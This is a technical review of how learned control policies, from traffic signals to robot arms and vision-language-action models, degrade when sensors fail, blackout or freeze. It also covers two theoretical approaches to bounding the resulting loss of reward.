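### A traffic light with faulty detectors

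Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, studied a task in which a zero has a specific meaning. Their policy controlled the lights at a simulated four-way junction, with traffic based on counts from a real one. It chose which of four groups of lanes got a green light, at intervals of at least ten seconds. Its observation contained the longest queue in each group and the time since that group last had a green light.

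A failed detector reported a queue of zero, which is also the correct reading for an empty lane. If the policy has learned to favour long queues, it is unlikely to give that lane a green light. The real queue grows while the reading stays at zero. Rodrigues and Azevedo included the time since the last green light partly to prevent this, because that number comes from a clock, not a detector.

The faults came in bursts. In one scenario, a working detector had a 1 percent chance of failing at each step, and a failed one had a 5 percent chance of recovering, so each detector was down about one-sixth of the time and outages lasted 20 steps on average. A second scenario divided both probabilities by ten, which made the average outage ten times longer but kept the share of missing readings the same. In a third, a single input stayed at zero for two hours.

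A policy trained without faults became very unreliable when it met the short bursts, and its travel times were sometimes extremely long. Policies trained with the faults did much better. Rodrigues and Azevedo trained them with and without ordinary dropout inside the network. The table gives average travel times in seconds:

| Fault | What fails | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
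| Short bursts | Single lanes | 315 | 222 |
| Short bursts | Whole groups of lanes | 355 | 286 |
| Long bursts | Single lanes | 259 | 233 |
| Long bursts | Whole groups of lanes | 437 | 281 |
| Two-hour outage | One lane | 223 | 215 |
| Two-hour outage | One group of lanes | 241 | 234 |

With no faults, the learned policy averaged 202 seconds, compared with 341 for lights on a fixed schedule, which need no detectors, and 300 for a conventional controller with working detectors. Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that the learned policy still significantly outperforms both. That is clearly true when single lanes fail and the network uses dropout. When whole groups fail in bursts, the advantage over the conventional controller shrinks to 14 to 19 seconds, which is about equal to or smaller than the variation between runs. Under those burst failures, the learned policy did worse than the fixed schedule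 if its network did not use dropout.

Longer outages raised travel times from 355 to 437 seconds for whole groups without dropout, but lowered them from 315 to 259 seconds for single lanes. How long a fault lasts matters, but these policies had trained with the same kind of outage they later faced, and some had evidently adapted.

### Why overlapping sensors help

The traffic policy is less affected by the loss of a single lane's detector because its observation contains only the longest queue in each group. Suppose two lanes have queues of eight and six cars. If the detector on the six-car lane fails, the reading stays at eight, and if the other fails instead, it drops to six. If both fail, the reading is zero.

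A network can gain similar protection by spreading its weights across redundant sensors. Suppose ten sensors measure the same quantity and the network uses their average. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the estimate drops by a tenth. A network that puts all its weight on one sensor loses the whole estimate if that sensor fails.

The 114 magnetic sensors in DIII-D provide overlapping information because the fields they measure depend on the same plasma. Sorokin and colleagues tested their policies in simulation with 33 of these sensors missing, matching the faults on the real machine. A policy trained for that set of faults kept the plasma's boundary within 3.4 centimetres of the target on average. The average was 4.0 centimetres for a policy trained with every sensor working and 4.1 centimetres for one trained with 30 percent of its sensors masked. Each version was trained only once,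 and one trained with lighter masking averaged 5.4 centimetres, so chance may account for some of the differences. Still, the result suggests that overlapping sensors can reduce the effect of missing readings without any special training.

The policy's error depends on which sensors remain as well as how many. With 58 of the 114 magnetic sensors, the policy trained with 30 percent masking had an average error of 5.7 centimetres when the researchers kept the most influential sensors and 8.1 centimetres when they chose the 58 at random. The most influential sensors lay close to the points that define the plasma's shape, especially where the gap to the inner wall is narrowest.

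In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) calculated how strongly the actions of a simulated four-legged robot's policies responded to each of nine types of signal, and found a more uneven distribution. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the linear and angular velocity of the body together accounted for about 80 percent of the influence. The direction of gravity mattered most while the robot was turning itself over after a fall, and joint positions mattered most once it stood. The same broken sensor could therefore be harmless or serious depending on what the robot is doing.

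New policies trained with only those four signal types performed 94 to 99 percent as well as policies with all nine. The signals are correlated, so a network can learn to do without some of them. Policies trained with only the other five types trotted at 12 percent of normal speed and bounded at 6 percent.

These figures come from networks that had a whole training run to adapt. Because its weights are fixed, a network that already relies on a foot-contact sensor does not start inferring contact from joint angles when the sensor breaks. The observation may still contain the information, but the policy has not learned to extract it.

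### Why a policy may rely on one input

Ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping a backup that it never needs. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) notes that training determines how much a policy relies on each input only implicitly, and usually with every input available.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, explain how learning from one input can limit learning from another. They studied robot arms trained by imitation, with camera images and proprioception (the gripper's position and opening) as inputs. Proprioception is just a few numbers, and they predict much of the expert's movement, so the network learns to use them quickly. This leaves only a small error between the predicted action and the expert's. Training adjusts the weights in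 proportion to that error, so the network then learns little from the images, even though proprioception doesn't include the object's position.

To find out when this matters, Lu and colleagues let an image-only policy carry out an assembly task, then handed control for ten steps to a policy that used both inputs. The switch had little effect while the arm was moving forward, but it caused noticeably more failures when the arm had to find the base or fit the parts together. The policy with both inputs had learned to use its camera less well than the image-only policy had.

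Masked training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. *Admissable* (2026) reports that a simulated four-legged robot trained this way still failed catastrophically when it lost one particular input.

Low reliance on a sensor can also be a bad sign. Rasool and colleagues trained some policies on depth images with realistic gaps, which were marked as missing and covered about a sixth of the wrist camera's view. These policies lost only 3 to 18 points when the depth images went flat, while policies trained on complete depth lost 35 to 52. But the policies trained with gaps also did no better than policies with colour alone, and they coped with the loss of depth largely because they had never learned to use it.

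## How much lost reward can be bounded in advance

A proof can cover every fault that fits its assumptions, whereas tests measure the damage only from faults that someone chose to simulate. Two papers from 2026 offer such proofs. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues assume that engineers know how often each sensor fails and derive a limit on the reward a policy loses. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues instead start from the loss that engineers will accept and calculate how far the sensors may depart from their specification.

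### The cost of one wrong action

The bound of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compares a policy with itself. In one case the policy receives every reading. In the other, the software sets the readings of failed sensors to zero. The proof needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Limited readings | −B_i ≤ h_i(s) ≤ B_i | The reading of sensor i never exceeds a fixed size B_i |
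| Smooth policy | W₁(π(o), π(o′)) ≤ L_π ‖o − o′‖₁ | Similar observations lead to similar actions |
| Smooth Q-function | Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≤ L_Q ‖a − a′‖ | Similar actions have similar long-term value |
| Mixing | τ is finite | Robot and sensors together gradually "forget" their starting condition |
| Independence | M_t is independent of S_t | The set of working sensors has no connection with the robot's state |

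Here π(o) is the policy's distribution over actions when it observes o, and ‖o − o′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding readings in o and o′. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a deterministic policy, it is the distance between the two actions.

Suppose some sensors are down in state s. The cost of acting at this step is

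Δ = V(s) − average of Q(s, a) over the actions chosen with failed readings at zero

V and Q both describe the policy with working sensors. Δ is therefore the future reward lost by choosing one action without the failed sensors and then having them all back. The smooth policy can shift its actions by at most L_π times the total size of the erased readings, and the smooth Q-function turns each unit of shift into a loss of at most L_Q. Together, these limits give

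|Δ| ≤ L_Q · L_π · (sum of |h_i(s)| over the failed sensors)

For the mass on a line with force u = −x − v, L_π is 1, because a one-unit change in either reading changes the force by one unit. If the velocity sensor drops out at v = 0.5, the force is wrong by 0.5. If each unit of force error reduces future reward by at most 2 units, the error at this step reduces it by at most 1.

A single step can lose at most C = L_Q · L_π · ΣB_i in reward, which happens when every sensor fails at its largest reading. The theorem covers only failures where the missing reading is replaced with zero. If the sensor freezes at an old value instead, the bound would have to use the gap between the frozen value and the true one, which can reach 2B_i, in place of the size of the erased reading.

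Assuming that the Q-function is smooth is demanding for robots that touch the ground. When the Go2 jumps a gap, a stride one centimetre too short can make it fall. The Q-value then drops sharply between two almost identical actions. L_Q must be large enough to cover that drop, and the same L_Q applies everywhere, including on flat ground where the stride hardly matters.

### Adding up the steps

Each wrong action also changes the states that follow, so it is not obvious that the costs of single steps add up to the lost return. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues bound the discounted sum

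S = |Δ₀| + γ|Δ₁| + γ²|Δ₂| + …

but leave its connection with the return implicit. The *performance-difference identity* supplies that connection. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it to compare two policies, using values scaled by 1 − γ. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same result in ordinary discounted values.

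Take a run with faults that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. V is still the value function for working sensors. At each step, calculate

r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

then multiply by γ^t and add up the results. Step 0 contributes γV(s₁) and step 1 contributes −γV(s₁), so the two cancel, as do all later pairs. What remains is the discounted return of the faulty run minus V(s₀), the expected return without faults. On average, the quantity at each step equals Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), and averaging this over the actions chosen without the failed sensors gives −Δ_t. Therefore

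expected return without faults − expected return with faults = average of (Δ₀ + γΔ₁ + γ²Δ₂ + …)

This equation is exact and requires no smoothness assumption. It counts the loss from each wrong action once, as if the sensors recovered immediately afterwards, and counts the loss from the next wrong action starting from the state the robot actually reached. Since |Δ| is never smaller than Δ, the average of S is at least the average lost return.

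The identity applies only to averages. S leaves out chance events, such as a robot slipping on a wet patch, so a limit on S that holds in 95 percent of runs does not bound the reward a robot collects in 95 percent of runs.

### The mean and the deviation

Let q_i be the fraction of time that sensor i is down and h̄_i the average size of its true reading. The average of S is at most

L_Q · L_π / (1 − γ) × Σ q_i h̄_i

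The factor 1 / (1 − γ) comes from adding up the discounts. (One line of the published proof contains it twice, but the theorem itself has it once, which is correct.)

A single run can go worse than average. With probability at least 1 − α, S exceeds its mean by no more than C · K, where

K = the smaller of √(2τ ln(2/α) / (1 − γ²)) + (4/3) τ ln(2/α) and 1 / (1 − γ)

The *mixing time* τ is the number of steps after which the joint state of the robot and sensors hardly depends on its starting state, meaning that no event's probability differs from its long-run value by more than one-eighth. When τ is large, bad spells last longer, so good and bad spells are less likely to even out within a run.

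Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute the inequality behind K to Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*. The comparable inequalities in that paper have different and mostly larger constants, although they use the variance of the summed quantity where Vogt-Lowell and colleagues use its maximum. A simpler inequality from the same paper, a version of McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains, provides a check. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 95 percent confidence, it gives K = 22.5√τ, up to the same cap of 100:

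| Mixing time τ | K in the published bound | K from Paulin's simpler inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 22 |
| 5 | 68 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 (cap) | 71 |
| 20 | 100 (cap) | 100 (cap) |

The exact constants matter less than the cap, which both versions reach within 20 steps. The cap is trivial because no step loses more than C in reward and the discounts add up to 100, so S can never exceed 100C. At the cap, the theorem's bound is 100C plus the mean, which is looser than this obvious limit.

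Even at τ = 1, the bound is useful only for a very insensitive policy. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 readings according to *Admissable*. Suppose each reading has an average size of 0.8 and a maximum of 3 after standardisation, and is missing 39 percent of the time, as in the experiments of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues. The mean term is then 100 × 11 × 0.39 × 0.8, or about 340, and the deviation term is 24 × 33, or about 800, before each is multiplied by L_Q · L_π.

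If the robot normally earns a reward of 1 per step, its discounted return is 100, and it cannot lose more than that if rewards are never negative. The bound of roughly 1,140 · L_Q · L_π is therefore informative only when it is below 100, which requires L_Q · L_π to be less than about 0.09. This means that an error of one standard deviation in one reading at one step must never reduce the return by more than about a tenth of a step's reward. A hopping robot that can fall over is unlikely to meet this condition.

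### Long outages

The paper estimates the mixing time from the fault model alone. It adds the failure and recovery probabilities for single sensors, does the same for groups, and divides ln 4 by the smaller sum. The published settings give 1.386 / 0.91, or about 1.5 steps. Dividing both group probabilities by 100 makes an outage last 111 steps on average and raises the estimate to 1.386 / 0.0145, or about 96 steps, which is far above the cap.

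The mean term is the same for brief flickers and long outages because the same fraction of readings is missing. The bounds therefore differ only in the deviation term, which is already at its cap for the long outages. The theorem does not cover a sensor that never recovers, because the mixing assumption requires every combination of working and failed sensors to remain possible.

The estimate of 1.5 steps is also too low for most robots. It measures how quickly the effect of the sensors' initial condition fades, but τ in the theorem is the mixing time of the robot and sensors together, which can't be shorter than that of the sensors alone and may be much longer. The mass on a line takes about 15 steps to halve a disturbance even when both its sensors work. With small random pushes added, its mixing time would probably be well over ten steps, so the deviation term would be near or at its cap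 even for the briefest outages.

Long outages also make it less plausible that sensor faults are independent of the state. The state may influence the faults, as when the Ingenuity helicopter's rotors raised dust. The faults may also influence the state, because a robot with missing readings goes to places it would otherwise avoid. A fault model that switches sensors off at random excludes only the first kind of dependence.

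The mass on a line is an example of the second kind. While its velocity reading is zero, the swing grows by about 0.5 percent a step, which compounds to about 74 percent over 111 steps. The swing shrinks once the sensor recovers. Large velocities therefore occur mainly while the velocity sensor is down, which is when the erased reading does the most damage.

Suppose a sensor is down 10 percent of the time, and its true reading has an average size of 1 when it is up and 3 when it is down. The erased readings contribute 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per step on average. The theorem's supposed upper limit uses the overall average of 1.2, giving 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, which is 2.5 times too low. With outages of one or two steps, the state has little time to change, so this error should be small.

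Replacing each average reading h̄_i with its maximum B_i keeps the mean term valid even if outages change the robot's state, but raises the term from about 340 to about 1,290 in the Hopper example. This is safer than using states from a run without faults, which would restore independence but make the performance-difference identity inapplicable, because the identity requires states from the faulty run.

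*Missingness-MDPs* (2026) covers cases where the chance that a reading is missing depends on the current state. For some types of dependence, its method learns the pattern from recorded runs, then computes a policy that, with a specified probability, is close to optimal. The paper cites proofs that no method can learn the observation function of an arbitrary POMDP from recorded runs.

### Why correlated faults disappear from the mean

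The mean term contains only the fraction of time each sensor is down, so it has the same value whether the sensors fail together or separately. This is because the proof bounds the reward lost at each step by adding a separate amount for each missing reading, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however strongly the parts are correlated.

The actual loss often depends on which sensors fail together, so it isn't a sum of separate losses for each sensor. For example, a policy might have two cameras that both measure the distance to an obstacle, where the true value is always 1. If the policy uses the larger reading, it loses nothing as long as one camera works. If each camera is down 10 percent of the time, both are down 1 percent of the time when faults are independent and 10 percent when every fault hits both.

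| | Independent faults | Common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average cost per step | 0.01 · L_Q | 0.10 · L_Q |
| Limit from the theorem | 0.20 · L_Q | 0.20 · L_Q |

The limit is valid for both designs, but it is the same for each, so an engineer couldn't use it to compare them. The deviation term doesn't help much either, because it depends on how long faults last and on the worst case C, where every sensor has failed. Paulin's inequalities that include a variance term would reflect the correlation, because the reward lost per step varies more when sensors fail together.

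Summing over sensors can also hide one that is especially important. *Admissable* instead defines robustness by the worst case, which is a policy's return when the single reading whose loss hurts most is missing for the whole run. This definition exposed the simulated four-legged robot's weak spot, which an average over all 105 readings could easily have hidden. The bound of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues applies a single L_π to all sensors, so L_π must be high enough for the most sensitive one. The bound could account for differences between sensors if it used a separate sensitivity for each.

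### How inaccurate the sensors may become

Kraske and colleagues start with a fixed policy and a nominal observation function, without requiring engineers to know the failure rates. They measure a deviation from that function by δ, the largest change in any of its probabilities. Their *Policy Observation Robustness Problem* is to find the largest δ for which the policy's expected return falls by no more than an acceptable amount under every observation function within that distance.

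Their method requires the policy to be a *finite-state controller*, which is a set of memory nodes, each with one action, and a table that gives the next node for each possible observation. In one case study, a rover must either drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer way round. The sand is passable if it is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular. The rover gets stuck in the other two combinations.

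The controller first measures grain size. It moves to node 2 if the reading is "large" and to node 3 if it is "small". Both nodes measure texture. The rover drives through if the reading is "smooth" at node 2 or "angular" at node 3. Driving through successfully earns 1, going round earns 0.9 and getting stuck earns 0.

Each measurement is correct 99 percent of the time, and the four types of sand are equally likely. The rover chooses wrongly only if exactly one of its two measurements is wrong, because two errors cancel. The chance of this is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2 percent. A wrong choice lowers the return by 0.1 in passable sand and 0.9 in impassable sand, so the expected return is 0.940.

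With δ = 0.1, the error rate of each measurement can rise to 11 percent. Kraske and colleagues distinguish two variants of the problem:

- In the fixed variant, which they call "sticky", the error rate can depend on the state and the action but not on earlier observations. The rover then chooses wrongly with probability 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 19.6 percent, and its return falls to 0.852.
- In the history-dependent variant, called "non-sticky", the error rate can also depend on what came before. In the worst case, the texture sensor is wrong 11 percent of the time after a correct size reading but only 1 percent of the time after a wrong one, when a second error would rescue the rover. The chance of a wrong choice is 0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.99, or 20.7 percent, and the return falls to 0.847.

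If a loss of 10 percent is acceptable, the largest permitted δ is 0.108 in the fixed variant and 0.101 in the history-dependent one. The history-dependent limit is never larger, because that variant allows every fixed error pattern and others. A constant calibration error fits the fixed variant, while a freeze fits the history-dependent one because a frozen reading depends on what the sensor measured earlier.

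### Searching for the limit

Increasing δ only adds possible observation functions, so the worst return cannot rise. If the loss is unacceptable at some δ, it is also unacceptable at every larger δ, so there is a single threshold to find.

*Robust Interval Search*, the algorithm of Kraske and colleagues, uses repeated halving to find the largest δ at which the loss is acceptable. It first tests δ = 1 and, if the loss is unacceptable, tests 0.5. If 0.5 is acceptable, the search continues between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5. After 24 halvings, the remaining interval is narrower than one ten-millionth.

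Finding the worst return for a given δ is the hard part. In the history-dependent variant, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider error rates that depend only on the controller's current node. Two histories that lead to the same node produce the same behaviour from then on, so the worst errors are also the same.

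The calculation can therefore use a Markov chain whose states pair a state of the world with a memory node. In each time step, the world first changes with known probabilities, and then an observation moves the controller to its next node with probabilities that can vary by up to δ. The algorithm works backwards through the chain, shifting as much probability as δ allows towards the worst next node. Separating the world's change from the controller's move ensures that the altered observation probabilities still add up to one. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of states in the chain.

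In the fixed variant, nodes 2 and 3 of the rover must have the same texture error rate, so the algorithm can't choose the worst value for each separately. Kraske and colleagues show that no algorithm can solve this variant in polynomial time unless P = NP, but that one can solve it in time at most exponential in the number of unknown probabilities.

On RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover decides which rocks to sample, the history-dependent search took 351 seconds for a version with 6,273 states. The fixed search took 12,487 seconds, although it looked only 35 steps ahead. On a problem with just 14 states but more unknown probabilities that mattered, the fixed search ran out of memory, while the history-dependent search finished in about 0.01 seconds.

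The method can also distinguish between policies that look equally good. In another case study, two policies for inspecting parts both accept about one faulty part in 100. One relies on a machine that is right 99 percent of the time, and the other is designed for a machine that is right only about 90 percent of the time. The second policy tolerates much more measurement error before it accepts an unacceptable share of faulty parts.

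### What a small δ leaves out

A dead sensor usually deviates far more than these thresholds allow. Suppose the rover's texture sensor sticks on "smooth". In angular sand, the probability of that reading rises from 0.01 to 1, a deviation of 0.99 where 0.108 is permitted. Under the same rewards, the rover's return falls from 0.940 to 0.700, a loss of about 26 percent. A rover that ignored its sensors and always took the long way round would earn 0.9.

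A policy has a guarantee against every possible pattern of false readings only if the search finds δ = 1. On a small version of RockSample, the policy lost at most 35 percent of its return even at δ = 1, so anyone who could accept that loss would not need to trust the sensor. On the Tiger problem, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, a deviation of 0.003 reduced the return by 5 percent, and a deviation of 0.047 reduced it by 85 percent.

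A deviation also cannot introduce new observations. An observation with zero probability in the nominal model keeps zero probability under any deviation, since the controller may have no rule for it. To analyse flagged missing readings, an engineer must therefore include "missing" in the nominal model with some small probability and give the controller a response to it. δ then covers both extra missing readings and extra false ones, so it may be stricter than necessary for a sensor that only drops readings.

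### Applying the guarantees to a large network

A large neural network does not fit the form that Kraske and colleagues require. The Go2's depth image has 5,046 pixels, which would allow about 10^1519 possible images even if each pixel could take only two values. Dividing the range of each of the robot's 12 joint angles into ten steps gives a trillion states before counting velocities or terrain, whereas the largest chain in the experiments had about 1.5 million. If the network has memory, the continuous numbers in that memory would also have to be converted into a finite list of nodes.

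A more realistic approach is to analyse a small decision layer above the network. An engineer could treat the camera and the network that interprets its images as a single sensor with three outputs, such as "gap ahead", "no gap" and "no image", and measure how often each occurs in each situation. A finite-state controller would then decide whether to jump, walk on or stop. The rover model has this form, with "smooth" and "angular" in place of raw images. The guarantee would cover only the simplified model, so the engineer would need separate evidence that the walking network carries out each decision as the model assumes.

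The bound of Vogt-Lowell and colleagues accepts continuous readings and actions but needs values for L_π and L_Q. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a difference gives a valid L_π, though it may be far higher than the network's actual sensitivity. Comparing the network's actions on many pairs of observations gives a lower figure, but not one proven to be valid, because the worst pair may not be among them. L_Q is harder to find because the true Q-function is unknown and training only approximates it.

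For large networks, this leaves simulation and physical tests as the main sources of evidence. Kraske and colleagues note that the error in an average over n simulated runs shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. The result applies only to the kinds of fault simulated.

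## Camera faults on robot arms

Tests on robot arms show in unusual detail how a camera fault affects a learned policy, because they can record every command, contact and dropped object as well as whether the arm finished its task. Most of this evidence comes from tests of *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to motions. VLAs learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so their failure rates may differ from those of policies trained by reinforcement learning.

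### Success after losing one camera

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. Both controlled a simulated arm in LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks such as putting a particular bowl on a plate. A scene camera shows the whole workspace, and a wrist camera moves with the gripper. The arm receives 20 commands a second, each with a movement, a rotation and an instruction to open or close the gripper.

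Suh and colleagues disabled one camera at a time, with either a blackout (an all-black image) or a freeze (the image from the moment the fault began, repeated). The fault began either at the start of the episode or just after the gripper closed. They also trained each vision-language-action model (VLA) twice, with and without proprioception, which here consists of eight numbers for the gripper's position, its orientation and the positions of its two fingers.

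The table gives success rates in percent for faults present from the start. Each rate pools 450 episodes, 150 from each of three LIBERO task suites (Spatial, Object and Goal).

| Policy | Working cameras | Scene blackout | Wrist blackout | Scene freeze | Wrist freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1 | 28.9 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without | 94.4 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
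| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7 | 51.6 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| GR00T without | 97.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

The wrist camera mattered more than the scene camera, and an outdated image hurt performance at least as much as a black one. Suh and colleagues trained each of the four policies only once, so some of the difference between the two VLAs may be due to chance.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) independently tested outdated and missing camera images on OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA. The model succeeded in 97 percent of episodes with normal images. With a scene-camera fault, it succeeded in 37 percent when the image was outdated and 43 percent when it was missing. With a wrist-camera fault, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. Five of the six models tested were more sensitive to wrist-camera faults than to scene-camera faults. Suh and colleagues found a much larger gap between outdated and missing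 scene images, so the size of the gap probably depends on the model and on how old the image is.

The effect also depends on when the fault begins. In the Spatial suite, π0.5 with proprioception never succeeded when the wrist image froze at the start, but it succeeded in 69 percent of episodes when the image froze after the gripper had closed. A held object stays in roughly the same place in the wrist image, so an old image is still partly correct. The policy needs the scene image to track how far the arm has carried the object, and it succeeded in only 7 percent of episodes when that image froze after the grasp.

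A separate test supports this explanation. Suh and colleagues paired a current image from one camera with a ten-frame-old image from the other, then checked which image the policy's action matched better. While carrying an object, π0.5 followed the scene camera in 57 to 62 percent of cases. At the other stages it mostly followed the wrist camera.

### Why a frozen image first gives normal commands

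A frozen image is correct at the moment it freezes, so the first command is correct too. The gripper then moves, but the image still shows it in its old position, so the policy commands nearly the same movement again. The controller of the mass on a line did the same when its position reading froze.

Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with that of the command at the same step of a matching run with working cameras. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. When the wrist image froze, the median similarity for the two policies with proprioception was 0.99 to 1.00 over the first second. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds it was −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T, so the commands no longer had any clear relation to the normal ones.

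Part of that drop comes from the comparison itself, because once the arm's position differs from its position in the normal run, even a sensible command would point in a different direction. But the same problem affects the comparison for wrist-camera blackouts, where the later medians were still about 0.75.

Suh and colleagues conclude that a blackout can change the direction of movement immediately. The effect was clearest in GR00T without proprioception, where the median was 0.50 in the first second of a wrist blackout. With proprioception, the early commands were nearly normal under blackout too (0.94 to 0.99), so the first second would not reliably distinguish the two faults.

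Even slightly outdated camera images can reduce a policy's success rate. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the simulated robot's hardware and setup but kept the LIBERO tasks the same. OpenVLA-OFT normally carries out eight commands over 0.4 seconds before it uses a new image. When the team slowed the arm to five commands a second, the same eight commands took 1.6 seconds, and success fell to about a tenth of normal. Using a new image every 0.4 seconds restored success to 80 percent of normal. Each command also moved the arm over three times as far at the slower rate, so stale images were not the only problem.

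### Similar success, different physical harm

A success rate does not distinguish an arm that stops harmlessly from one that sweeps the table clear. Suh and colleagues therefore recorded six physical measures:

| Measure | What counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The robot touches something other than the target object or the table | Share of time steps |
| Disturbance | Another object stays more than 2 cm from its starting place for six steps in a row | Share of episodes |
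| Sustained force | Contact force exceeds 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg, for at least five steps in a row | Share of episodes |
| Excessive joint speed | Any joint exceeds the manufacturer's speed limit | Share of episodes |
| Closeness to a joint limit | Either of two chosen joints enters a small margin (0.05 on a normalised scale) next to its limit | Share of episodes |
| Drop | After a firm grasp, both fingers lose contact and the target falls more than 5 cm in a tenth of a second | Share of episodes |

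The next table gives results in percent of episodes for π0.5 with proprioception in the Spatial suite, with faults from the start:

| Camera input | Success | Disturbance | Sustained force | Excessive joint speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working cameras | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene blackout | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene freeze | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist blackout | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
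| Wrist freeze | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

The arm failed in most episodes under both wrist-camera faults, but it disturbed other objects eight times as often when the image froze as when it went black. It was in contact with other objects 19.5 percent of the time during a freeze and 1.4 percent during a blackout, compared with 2.0 percent in normal operation. The average movement command was about the same size under both faults, so the difference probably comes from where the arm moved rather than how strongly.

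GR00T showed the same contrast. Joint speed was excessive in 3 percent of episodes when the wrist camera blacked out and in 82 percent when its image froze. The share of episodes with a joint near its limit rose from 21 percent with the blackout to 81 percent with the freeze. The force measure is harder to interpret because it includes contact between parts of the robot, and the simulator did not record which surfaces touched.

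Most of the extreme joint behaviour took several seconds to appear. When the wrist image froze after the gripper had closed, joints moved too fast in 7 percent of episodes for π0.5 and 27 percent for GR00T, compared with none under a blackout. In the first 2.5 seconds, the difference between the two faults was zero for π0.5 and 3 percentage points for GR00T. A short test would therefore miss most of this behaviour, and a monitor that stopped the arm within two seconds could prevent much of it.

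When the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 and GR00T without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7 and 42.7 percent of episodes, respectively. When the image froze instead, each policy dropped it in 6.7 percent. The policies also switched between closing and opening the gripper more often under blackout. With proprioception, which includes the positions of the fingers, the drop rates under blackout were 4.0 and 6.7 percent. These were still higher than the rates under a freeze (2.0 and 4.0 percent), but the differences are small and could be due to chance.

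### Ten trials per condition on a real arm

Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a WidowX, a small physical robot arm, in a task that involved putting a black block in a bowl. They trained the policy on 100 demonstrations and ran ten trials for each condition, with each fault present from the start. With proprioception, the arm succeeded in all ten trials when the cameras worked, nine when the scene camera was black, five when it was frozen, and none when the wrist camera had either fault. Without proprioception, it failed every trial in which the scene camera was black or frozen.

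In two of the nine successful trials under scene blackout, the arm touched something it should not have. Counting only the blocks in bowls would have missed these contacts.

Ten trials are too few for precise comparisons. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 24 to 76 percent, and the difference between nine and five successes could easily be chance. It is much clearer that the wrist camera matters, since the policy succeeded in none of the 20 trials with wrist-camera faults and in 14 of the 20 with scene-camera faults.

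The trials covered one arm, one task and one VLA, and an operator judged whether a contact or drop had occurred. They also could not fully test the extreme joint motion that appeared in simulation, because the controller limited the size of each command and kept the joints a degree inside their limits. Freezing did not consistently reduce the measured distances to the joint limits, although the simulation suggests it would.

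### What proprioception can replace

To find out which parts of an image matter, Suh and colleagues made selected objects or parts of the robot invisible to one camera while leaving them physically in place. The table gives success rates in percent in the Spatial suite:

| Hidden from the camera | π0.5 without proprioception | π0.5 with | GR00T without | GR00T with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and palm, scene view | 18.7 | 63.3 | 44.0 | 74.0 |
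| Fingers, wrist view | 25.3 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| Objects, scene view | 36.0 | 42.0 | 57.3 | 82.7 |
| Objects, wrist view | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The eight numbers describe where the gripper is, so they can partly replace a picture of it, but they don't give the bowl's position. When the objects disappeared from the wrist view, the scene camera still showed them, but neither policy had learned to guide a grasp from the scene camera alone.

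Proprioception sometimes made a failed attempt less dangerous. When the objects were hidden from the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded equally often with and without proprioception, but it touched other things for 9.5 percent of the time with proprioception and 12.6 percent without it. When the WidowX's wrist camera was blacked out, the joint closest to its limit typically stayed about 10 degrees from that limit with proprioception and less than half a degree from it without. But when the wrist image froze from the start in simulation, π0.5 disturbed other objects slightly more often with proprioception than without it.

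Many VLAs hardly need an accurate report of the arm's pose while the cameras work. Cui and colleagues added random errors of about 1 centimetre and 2 degrees to the reported pose of the gripper. The average success rate across eight VLAs was 0.931 with the errors and 0.932 without them. Two of the models never pass the reported pose to the network, so the errors could not have affected them. OpenVLA-OFT does receive it, but its success rate in the Spatial suite stayed at 0.970 even when the reported pose was completely corrupted, probably because the images show where the arm is.

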